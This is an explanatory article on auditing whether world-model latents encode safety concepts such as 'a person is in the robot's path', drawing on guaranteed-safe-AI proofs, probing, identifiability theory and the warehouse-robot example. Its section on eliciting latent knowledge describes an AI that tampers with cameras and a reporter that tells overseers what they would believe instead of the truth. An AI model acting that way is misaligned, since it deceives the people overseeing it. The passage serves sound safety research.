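# Auditing the latent variables of learned world models against human concepts

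## What a world model's latent variables are, and why a safety proof has to read them

A world model predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. A robot can use one to compare courses of action before carrying any out, and a learning program can practise inside one instead of in a real factory. Engineers write some world models by hand, as physics simulators, but many recent ones are neural networks that learn from recorded video or other sensor data. Such a network compresses each observation into a long list of numbers and makes its predictions about those numbers. These unlabelled numbers are the model's latent variables, or latents.

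Safety requirements are written in terms of things like people, collisions and heat, rather than latent variables. A concept is a human category that a safety requirement uses, such as "a person is in the robot's path". An audit of latents against concepts tests whether the numbers inside the model represent that concept, and how reliably. This matters to researchers who want to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, because their proofs would be about the model's predictions and only indirectly about the warehouse or the road.

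The term "world model" is used loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, sorts them by output into renderers (pixels), simulators (the state of the world), and planners (actions). It borrows reinforcement learning's distinction between the state, a complete description of every object with its position and velocity, and an observation, the partial view that reaches an agent. A camera frame is an observation, and it may not show a person standing behind a pallet, who is part of the state. Safety requirements concern the state, but a learned world model receives only observations.

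### The parts of a world model

The encoder h maps an observation x, such as a camera frame, to a latent z = h(x). The latent dynamics f predicts the next latent, f(z, a), from the current latent and an action a. Feeding that prediction back into f with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and repeating this produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. Some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent back into an observation so that a person can look at what the model predicts.

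Real systems usually compute the latent from a history of observations and actions, since one frame rarely shows everything, and many predict a probability distribution over next latents instead of a single value. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, defines the world model in this more general form and cautions that the internal state need not equal the physical state. The internal state is a learned summary of the history, and it can be good enough for one question but useless for another. For example, two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in the variable that determines whether an action is safe.

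In an invented example, a warehouse robot steers by a camera, and its makers have trained a world model on 1,000,000 frames from that camera. A person is in the robot's path in 200 of them, or one frame in 5,000. The robot must never drive into an occupied area. Here x is a frame, a is a command to the wheels, and z is perhaps several hundred thousand numbers, none of which anyone assigned to represent people. To look for people in z, an auditor would freeze the model, label some frames "path occupied" or "path clear", and train a small classifier to tell the two apart from their latents. A classifier trained this way to read a concept from frozen latents is called a probe.

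### Three families an auditor meets

What ends up in z depends on what training rewarded, and the main families differ on exactly this point.

Dreamer, a line of agents from Google DeepMind, has been the standard recurrent model trained by reconstruction. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third generation. In this version, the encoder computes the latent from the current image and a running memory of earlier steps, while a separate predictor estimates the latent from the memory alone. A decoder rebuilds the image, and the reconstruction error forces information about the scene into the latent. Another term in the training objective, at a tenth of the weight, pushes the latents toward whatever is easy to predict, and so away from events such as a worker stepping out from between two racks. The memory helps with people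 who pass out of view. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts this use of memory with earlier models that inferred each latent without any history.

Joint-embedding models have no decoder. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid patches of video and trained a network to predict the latents of the missing patches rather than their pixels. The aim is for the latents to keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out what is not, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. After training on more than a million hours of video, they froze the encoder and trained a latent dynamics model for a robot arm on under 62 hours of robot recordings. Each frame becomes a 16 × 16 grid of vectors of 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers in all. To plan, the robot searches for actions whose predicted latent is closest to the latent of a picture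 of the goal. Planning uses no object labels and produces no decoded picture for an auditor to inspect. The designers never had to decide whether the latents should keep or leave out a person at the far end of an aisle.

Video generators predict latents and then decode them into footage. In NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), a frozen encoder compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 32 × 32 in space, so a distant person may fit inside a single 32 × 32 block. A transformer then generates the latents of the coming frames by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Actions enter as extra tokens, each representing the change from one moment of video to the next. Google's Genie 4, previewed in October 2026, lets users steer through a generated world in real time. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, it relies on a second Google model for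 realistic visuals and a third for consistency between frames. An auditor would therefore first have to find out where the state of the scene is held. Being able to watch the output helps with inspection, but only within limits, because a renderer produces, in World Labs' phrase, "what a viewer would see, not what is."

The families are also converging. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) first trains an encoder and decoder on video, freezes them, and then trains a transformer to denoise the latents, much as *Cosmos 3* does. An auditor therefore learns less from the family name than from knowing which component produced the latents and which training objective shaped that component. In models with this split design, the auditor can also read either the frozen encoder's output or the activations inside the transformer, and the two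 may carry different information.

Wang and colleagues also describe models that learn only the rewards and values needed to plan for a task, and reconstruct nothing. If the warehouse robot was rewarded for delivering pallets, and people almost never affected deliveries in the training data, such a model could predict reward very well from latents that don't distinguish an aisle with a person in it from an empty one.

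### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a safety argument in which these latents matter. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. For systems where failure would be very harmful, they want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

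A safety proof needs a world model because people want guarantees about outcomes, such as that nobody gets hit. Without a model of how a wheel command leads to an outcome, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether the robot brakes when given a certain kind of image. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, though it need not be complete, and that its relevant parts be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs. For the warehouse, the model must contain something that corresponds to an occupied area, because otherwise the requirement cannot be written in the model's terms.

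The proposal states that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.90.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

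| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human domain experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
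| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Dreamer, V-JEPA 2 and the video generators are all at Level 1 as trained. An expert can compare a Level 1 model's predictions with what happens, but its variables have no stated meaning to agree or disagree with. At Level 3, every variable has a name and every causal link is a claim that people can dispute. A Level 3 model of the warehouse might have variables for the robot's speed, its braking distance and each worker's position. It need not predict what the workers will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each human, such as any movement up to a certain walking speed, and requiring the verifier to check them all. Machine learning may help produce a Level 3 model, for instance if an AI writes it as a program that people can read. An audit of latents is instead an attempt to give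 meaning to some of the variables in an existing Level 1 model. Even a very successful audit would leave most of the model unexplained, well short of Level 3.

### The binding between latents and concepts

Specifications have their own scale, from Level 0, where there is no specification, to Level 7, where the specification encodes everything people might want in every context. At Level 3, people write the specification by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. At Level 4, the one that matters for learned world models, the specification is a logical formula at the top level, but some of its terms are neural components that have learned to link human concepts to physical states. These components are uninterpreted, meaning that nobody has explained how they arrive at their outputs.

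"If the path is occupied, do not drive forward" is a one-line formula, but no engineer can define "occupied" in terms of pixels or of 360,448 latents. A network can learn the definition from examples, and the meaning of the formula then depends on the network.

Let s be the real state of the warehouse, and let c(s) equal 1 if a person is in the robot's path and 0 otherwise. The verifier cannot use c, because it has no access to s. Instead it uses a stand-in g, such as a probe, which takes a latent and returns 1 or 0. Suppose the controller may choose action a only if g returns 0 for the predicted next latent, f(h(x), a). A verifier can prove that the controller always obeys this rule. But the requirement is that the robot takes a only if c(s′) = 0, where s′ is the state a actually leads to. To derive the requirement from the rule, the proof needs a further premise: whenever c(s′) = 1, g(f(h(x),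 a)) = 1.

This premise is the binding, and the proof assumes it without establishing it. It holds only if the encoder kept the information about the person, the latent dynamics carried it forward correctly, and g picks it out. If the encoder gives an occupied aisle and an empty one the same latent, no choice of g can distinguish them. The premise rules out misses but not false alarms, because a miss breaks the requirement, while a false alarm only delays the robot with an unnecessary stop.

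Suppose that the person wears a high-visibility vest in most of the 200 frames, and that g has learned to respond to the vest. The verifier can still prove that the robot never advances when g returns 1, but the robot drives into a visitor in a dark coat because g does not return 1 for that visitor. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the fault, because every line of it is correct. Only an audit of the binding, which compares g with c on real scenes, could find it.

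A more cautious specification makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. For the robot, one such condition might be to enter only floor that is positively known to be empty, so that no one has to define a person. "Empty floor" is still a concept, though, and if the robot identifies it from a camera model's latents, somebody has to show that those latents distinguish empty floor from floor with a person lying on it.

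Engineers already rely on such bindings in systems that come with no proof. In latent-space safe control, a constraint such as "no overheating" or "no spill" is a classifier over the latent state, and the controller uses the world model's predictions to avoid latents that the classifier marks as failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) challenges the usual assumption that the latents contain the information the classifier needs. Sometimes the observations are insufficient to determine whether the robot is currently violating the constraint, as when a camera films a pan whose temperature isn't visible, and the learned controllers then fail to avoid danger. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic abstraction alongside the predictive model to support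 formal reasoning. The verifier would then have named symbols instead of raw latents, but a symbol called "occupied" would still have to be compared with real aisles, just as g must be.

The comparison needs a source of truth from outside the model. In the warehouse example, that source is the labels. The 200 positive frames exist only because somebody looked at the footage and decided what counted as being in the robot's path.

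## Stating the concept, and why the model may have no category that matches it

Before comparing a concept with the latents, the auditor has to turn a phrase in the requirement into a predicate, a rule that returns 1 or 0 for every state of the warehouse. "A person is in the robot's path" is too vague to label frames with. The auditor has to define the path, which could be the strip of floor that the robot will cover before it can stop, plus half a metre on either side. The auditor also has to decide when a partly visible person counts, since people often come into view one limb at a time.

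Suppose the robot is about to turn round the end of a shelf, and a worker is standing just behind the shelf, inside the strip. The path is occupied, but the frame shows only shelving. An annotator who sees only that frame will write 0, while one who watched the worker walk there five seconds earlier will write 1. If 10 of the 200 occupied frames are like this, labelling frame by frame leaves 190 positives, and the audit counts a probe as correct when it misses the worker in the other 10.

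A reflection produces the opposite error. If a steel door ahead of the robot reflects a worker standing off to one side, the image shows a person in the path although the path is clear. When an arm appears at the edge of the frame because someone outside the strip is reaching across it, even full knowledge of the state doesn't settle the label. The label depends on whether the rule counts any part of a body or only the spot where the person stands. Given the purpose of the requirement, the rule should count the arm, because the robot could break it.

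Labels should record the actual state rather than what the robot's camera shows. For hidden people and reflections, the auditor therefore needs another source, such as a ceiling camera, position tags on staff, or staged scenes. A few frames will stay undecided under any rule. The auditor can give them a third label, have the controller treat that label as "occupied", and report how many there were. Any later proof about "occupied" will apply to the concept as this written rule defines it.

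### Five claims about having a concept

"The model has the concept of an occupied path" can mean at least five things, each requiring more of the model than the one before.

1. **The information is in the latent.** Some function of z, however complicated, returns c(s).
2. **It can be read out simply.** A small probe, such as a weighted sum of the latents compared with a threshold, returns c(s).
3. **It has a variable or slot of its own.** One latent, or one block of latents, carries c and little else.
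4. **Rollouts carry it forward.** The probe also gives the right answer on predicted latents, so that g(f(h(x), a)) = c(s′), and it goes on doing so over several steps.
5. **The model's predictions depend on it.** If an experimenter changes the part of the latent that encodes an occupied path, the predictions change as they would if a person had stepped in or out.

Claim 1 is easy to satisfy, because even an encoder that copied the frame would meet it for everything the frame shows. The claims are only roughly ordered, since Claims 4 and 5 can hold without Claim 3 if the model spreads the concept over thousands of latents. The binding premise of a safety proof is the half of Claim 4 that rules out misses. A good probe score on current frames supports only Claim 2.

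Claim 5 guards against a probe that reads something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. Suppose motion sensors switch on the aisle lights whenever somebody walks in. A probe for people could score very well by reading the latents for the lights, even if the model's predictions of what the robot will bump into don't depend on people at all.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives a formal definition close to Claim 5. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a floor plan as its world model if its computation splits into two stages and the robot's position on the plan can be recovered between them. The definition also requires checking that this result doesn't follow trivially from the data or the task. The warehouse example needs such a check too, because a probe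 that detects people from the latents shows little about the model if an equally small probe can detect them from the raw pixels.

### Why a learned ontology may divide the world differently

An ontology is the set of categories and variables into which a model or a person divides the world. A world model learns its ontology in training, which keeps whatever distinctions reduce prediction error, and people may have no words for some of them. For predicting the next frame of a video, a worker standing still is much like a pillar, because neither will have moved, and a walking worker has more in common with a moving forklift. A model could predict most of the footage well with one category for things that stay still and another for things that move. People would fall into both categories, so neither would match the concept "person".

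The same worry applies to models that predict latents instead of pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), which covers V-JEPA 2 among others, notes that predicting latents can improve a model's understanding of the future, but doesn't prove that the latents keep the distinctions relevant to reward or to which states the agent can reach. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that a network can often memorize its data or rely on superficial patterns instead of representing the variables that generated the data. Even when a good general-purpose representation exists, learning it explicitly is often not optimal, because it may include parts that the task doesn't need. The paper also gives sufficient conditions for networks to recover the generating variables, in a setting with many tasks and a bias toward simple functions,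 so mismatch should be tested for rather than assumed.

The categories found in language models also match human ones only in part. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined BERT and ELMo, two early text encoders, by training a yes-or-no classifier that had to reach its answer through subclasses it learned without labels. Some of the resulting categories matched human ones, including whether a name belongs to a person. Others reflected distinctions missing from the standard label sets, such as the one between large and small numbers. Video models, similarly, do not store physics in the form a physics engine would.

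*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons a system might learn unfamiliar categories: reality can be divided up in many ways, some unfamiliar divisions may be more useful than ours, and the true structure of the world may itself be strange. The essay predicts that these pressures will mostly affect theoretical and specialized concepts. For perceptual concepts such as tables, trees and people, it argues that a system that already picks them out reliably may have no better features to switch to as it improves. This is encouraging for the warehouse, but it assumes that the system already picks out people reliably, which an audit has to check. Reserving a variable for "person" in the design doesn't guarantee this either, because an optimizer can use that variable for something else.

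### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described this problem before today's world models existed. It considered an agent whose goal refers to the states of its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old goal may have no meaning in the new model, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the definition has nothing to refer to.

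One escape is to define the goal over sensor readings, which survive any change of model. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, because the builders care about the environment and any signal is only a proxy for it. (The warehouse version would be a rule about pixels, which the reflection in the steel door would trigger.)

De Blanc's alternative was to map the states of the new ontology to those of the old one. If U assigns a value to each old state and φ is the map, then U(φ(s)) assigns a value to each new state s. The map may be probabilistic, and a second map runs the other way. A program searches for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give the outcome the first model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

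The test case was an agent in a corridor. Its original model of the corridor has four positions, and its new model has five. Its goal, defined in the original model, is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, which preserved the goal. It mapped the new middle position to the old second position with probability 0.503 and to the old third position with probability 0.496.

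The same map would have worked less well for a different goal. If the rule had been "never stand in the third position", the map would forbid the new fourth position outright and the new middle one with probability 0.496. Neither model contains anything that would determine whether the middle position was really forbidden, so somebody would have to decide, as with the arm across the path.

An auditor's probe g corresponds to φ, since it maps a human category onto the model's states. If a company retrains its world model on footage from a second warehouse, the retraining replaces those states, and a probe fitted to the old latents may return nonsense. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies, and a latent of several hundred thousand numbers is far too large for it. Modern audits instead fit g to labelled examples, though this has its own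 difficulty.

### The diamond and the camera

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Given the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, a learned predictor predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would achieve this by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal variables. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

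The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but only for scenes they are confident about. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into the human category. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator looks for the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator instead takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

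In the training scenes, people can see what happened, so their conclusions are correct. Both reporters therefore give the same correct answers, and the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when people need the reporter's answer. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator matches them better because it reproduces those mistakes.

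A probe for "occupied" has the same ambiguity. If annotators label only frames in which they can see whether the path is clear, two different probes can fit every label. One uses what the latents encode about where people are, and the other uses what the frame looks like. If a worker is behind the end of the shelf and the model's memory has kept track of them, the first probe returns 1 (occupied) and the second returns 0 (clear). Planning makes this worse, because a robot that searches for actions leading to latents the second probe marks "clear" will tend to favour routes where shelving hides people, even if nobody intended that.

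The natural remedy is to label cases that would fool an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who arranged the tampering supply the label, as an auditor does when staging a hidden worker. This rules out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that copies an extremely careful observer, who misses only the tricks no human could think of. They also consider penalizing complicated reporters, since simulating all of a person's inference seems harder than looking up whether the diamond is there. But the translator grows more complicated as the predictor does, and once the predictor is large enough, the simulator is simpler.

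In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals, awarded prizes to 32, and had a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family would penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. For example, if a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, the human simulator's answer flips abruptly once the screen goes up between two frames, while the truth stays the same. The penalty works only if similar situations have similar latents. A predictor might instead store something like sentences, in which inserting the word "not" reverses the meaning.

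*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The agent may learn to simulate the evaluation instead. The proof assumes that each question names a variable that exists in the environment's causal model, so the difficulty remains even when the questioner and the system share a vocabulary. The theorem doesn't establish how often training goes wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the model.

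The warehouse auditor is better placed than the owner of the diamond. Christiano and colleagues deliberately sought a method that works in the worst case, for systems whose plans no human can follow, and they set border cases aside to concentrate on clear ones. The warehouse auditor can stage a scene with a hidden worker and know for certain that the worker is there. Staged scenes cover only the kinds of concealment that somebody thought of, but those may be most of the kinds that occur in a warehouse.

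The report also considers a harder case, in which the predictor has no variable for the diamond at all. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects while the predictor represents atoms. Christiano and colleagues think such a simple mismatch is unlikely. They worry more about mismatches in which the predictor's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human categories and can't be explained briefly.

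### Natural latents

Some researchers expect mismatch to be uncommon. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that certain categories depend more on the world than on the observer, so very different learners will develop them. If this is true of "person", an auditor can assume that a matching pattern exists somewhere in the latents and search for it. If the search fails, the auditor would have reason to suspect the probe or the training data before suspecting that the model has no matching category.

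Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything the two have in common.
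- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to determine Λ.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk provides no further information about the details of a distant one.

If Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, it is guaranteed to determine Alice's exactly when hers is natural. Bob's latent must carry everything that X₁ and X₂ share. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent on their own, then her latent is part of what they share, so Bob's must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice has no guarantee if either one fails to determine hers.

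The useful part for an audit is that the human concept only needs to satisfy redundancy, as long as the model's latent satisfies mediation. Let X₁ be the frames up to now and X₂ the frames still to come, for a fixed sequence of actions. Mediation means that the latent holds everything in the past that bears on the future, as a good world model's latent should. The concept "the path is occupied now" is redundant if a person could recognize it from the past frames alone and also from the future frames alone. In that case the latent must contain it, which establishes Claim 1 without training a probe. Claim 2 does not follow, because the function that recovers the concept from the latent may be very complicated.

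The conditions fail in familiar situations. If a worker has been behind the shelf since before the robot arrived, the past frames do not show the worker, and the guarantee no longer holds. Wentworth and Lorell also state that natural latents do not always exist.

The theorem allows for approximation, but an error that is small for a common concept can be too large for a rare one. In one worked example, somebody flips a biased coin 1,000 times, records the majority result, and repeats the process. The two majorities usually agree, and by the theorem, the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. This is a good bound for the majority, which carries about one bit. But "occupied" is true in only one frame out of 5,000, so its total uncertainty is about 0.0027 bits. An error bound of 0.12 bits is more than 40 times that, so even a latent with no information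 about people would satisfy it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The other optimistic argument, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is empirical. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from images or text. If this held in full, an auditor could check the latents of one model and apply the results to others. A probe that worked on one robot's world model would need only an adapter to work on the next.

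The most direct test on world models mostly supports the idea that different models learn similar representations. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same latent dynamics network on top of different frozen image encoders, in five simulated environments that included mazes, rope and granular material. They measured similarity by counting how many of a situation's nearest neighbours in one model's latents were also among its nearest in another's. The dynamics networks generally grew more alike during training with three families of transformer encoder, but similarity stayed low with ResNet, an older convolutional design. The team also joined the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another through a small adapter, and several of these hybrids could still plan with limited loss of performance. Some of the agreement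 may come from the dynamics networks sharing an architecture and training data.

New evidence has weakened the broader hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when two networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure the score expected by chance. For one widely used measure of overall similarity, the correction reduced the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, at about 0.85, and held for video encoders too, but agreement about distances did not. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other.

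Even that may hold only at a coarse level. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test on image and text models with a much larger collection of items. With 1,024 items, the two models shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. In a small collection, two models can pick the same neighbours simply because there are no closer items to pick. Two image models or two language models still shared 35% to 62%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also cite Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment depends on how similar the two kinds of data are and how much information they share.

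If captions are a fair stand-in for human categories, this is encouraging for telling people from forklifts but discouraging for telling an arm just inside the strip from one just outside it. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier studies established convergence over groups of images, and shows that the choice of individual images can raise or lower it. An auditor could reasonably use agreement between models to decide where to look for a concept or to draft a probe, but would still have to test that probe on every new model.

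A high similarity score also cannot show that two models represent the intended concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what determines a representation's content, and so risks mistaking a shared spurious correlation for a shared concept. If two warehouse models both learned to detect high-visibility vests instead of people, their latents could agree almost perfectly, yet both would miss a visitor in a dark coat.

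## Why unlabelled data cannot settle what each latent variable means

Labels for the warehouse are expensive because somebody has to watch footage, stage scenes and decide borderline cases. Unlabelled frames cost almost nothing, and the robot's makers have a million of them. But mathematicians have proved that, without further assumptions, unlabelled frames alone do not determine the latents. A well-trained model may not have one variable for the worker's position and another for the lighting, so the auditor cannot assume that each variable only needs a name.

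### Identifiability and its three usual ambiguities

Suppose a scene has ground-truth factors s = (s₁, …, s_d), such as a worker's position and the brightness of the lights, and an unknown process m turns them into a frame, x = m(s). Training uses only x. Whether it can recover s depends on identifiability, the guarantee that every model that fits the data equally well recovers the same latents.

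*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin to show how data can fail to determine a model's parameters. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = σ = 1 as for μ = σ = 2. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation algorithm can distinguish these settings, because the problem is in the model itself.

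Latents can never be fully identified, because the data do not determine even their order. Proofs therefore show only that the latents can be recovered up to a stated ambiguity, meaning the changes to the latents that the data cannot rule out.

| Ambiguity | Learned latents, given true factors s | What the auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Each latent is one factor times a constant, in unknown order | Find the right latent, its sign and its units |
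| Separate nonlinear distortion | Each latent is a function of one factor, in unknown order | Find the right latent and work out its scale point by point |
| Invertible linear mixing | z = As, for an unknown invertible matrix A | Find the weighted sum of latents that gives each factor |

Latents stay disentangled when they are permuted, rescaled or separately distorted, because each still carries a single factor. A distortion that preserves order, such as taking the logarithm of a worker's distance, is harmless because the auditor can move the threshold. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that some proofs guarantee less, and for the simplest models guarantee only that the square of each factor can be recovered. If the factor is how far a worker stands to the left or right of the robot's centre line, its square does not show which side the worker is on.

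Under linear mixing, the latents jointly hold all the information, but none of them need mean anything by itself.

### Rotating the factors

Take two independent factors, each following a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance of the point (s₁, s₂) from the origin. Now rotate the point by any angle θ:

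u₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ  
u₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Rotation preserves distances and areas, so the density of (u₁, u₂) has the same formula. The new variables are again independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes both factors unless θ is a multiple of 90°.

A rival model can use u₁ and u₂ as its latents and have its decoder rotate them back by θ before applying m. Every angle θ gives such a rival, and each one generates the same frames with the same frequencies as the true model, so they all fit the data perfectly. Statisticians have known about this problem in factor analysis for decades and call it factor rotation.

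Factors with other distributions can avoid this problem if m is linear. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and turning the square by 45° produces a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) recounts that, when m is linear, independent factors are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian.

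A camera is not a linear device, however, and once m can be any smooth invertible function the rotation comes back by a detour:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues) writes this as a single map, F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F. Here F converts the factors to percentiles, Φ does the same for standard Gaussians, and R is the rotation. Only R mixes the factors, and F⁻¹, applied last, restores their original distributions.

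For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rotation of 45°, the values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0) when mapped to a bell curve, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) when mapped back to an even spread. If the first factor drops to 0.5 and the second stays the same, both latents drop to 0.5, so a change in one real factor has changed both latents.

### What the theorems assume

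Independence is an even weaker requirement than the rotation suggests. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but we can keep height as one variable and replace weight with its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is spread evenly at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two variables together still determine weight. Starting from weight, or from some blend of the two, gives different independent pairs. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit this construction to Darmois, who published it in 1952.

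In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that when independent factors pass through an unrestricted mixing function, there are infinitely many ways to decompose the data into independent components. They also showed how to construct families of these decompositions. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen adds the condition that the data have no temporal structure.

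Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) brought the result to deep learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that, for two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof is the four-step detour above, with a rotation-like matrix that has no zero entries.

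Two worlds could produce identical frames, one from the original factors and the other from the mixed ones. A training method that uses only frames would have to return the same latents in both, even though latents that are disentangled in one world are completely entangled in the other.

The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. The dependent case matters in a warehouse where motion sensors switch on the lights when somebody walks in, because the lighting then depends on whether anyone is there. Gresele and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction yields independent components whether or not the real factors were independent. They conclude that, for unordered data, no single fixed distribution over the latents is enough to make them identifiable.

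### Two models of the same warehouse

Suppose that p measures how far a worker reaches into the robot's path and l measures the brightness of the aisle. For simplicity, p and l are independent standard Gaussians, and the path counts as occupied when p exceeds 3.54, which happens in one frame out of 5,000. Model A has the latents p and l, while Model B has u = (p + l)/√2 and v = (p − l)/√2.

The two models also predict the same future frames for any sequence of wheel commands, because model B's latent dynamics can unmix u and v, apply model A's dynamics, and mix the result again. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives the formula for a linear system. If the true state moves from z to Az + Ba under action a, a model whose latent is y = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, predicts QAQᵀy + QBa as its next latent. Under the paper's conditions, training recovers the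 state and its dynamics only up to such a Q, even though the model is given the actions.

An auditor who inspects model B might notice that u rises when a worker steps forward, name it "person", and have the robot stop when u exceeds 3.54. The robot would stop in one frame out of 5,000, exactly as often as it should, because u has the same distribution as p. But it would stop in only about 12% of the occupied frames (about 24 of the 200). For example, a worker at p = 3.6 in a dim aisle with l = −1 gives u = 1.84, well below the threshold.

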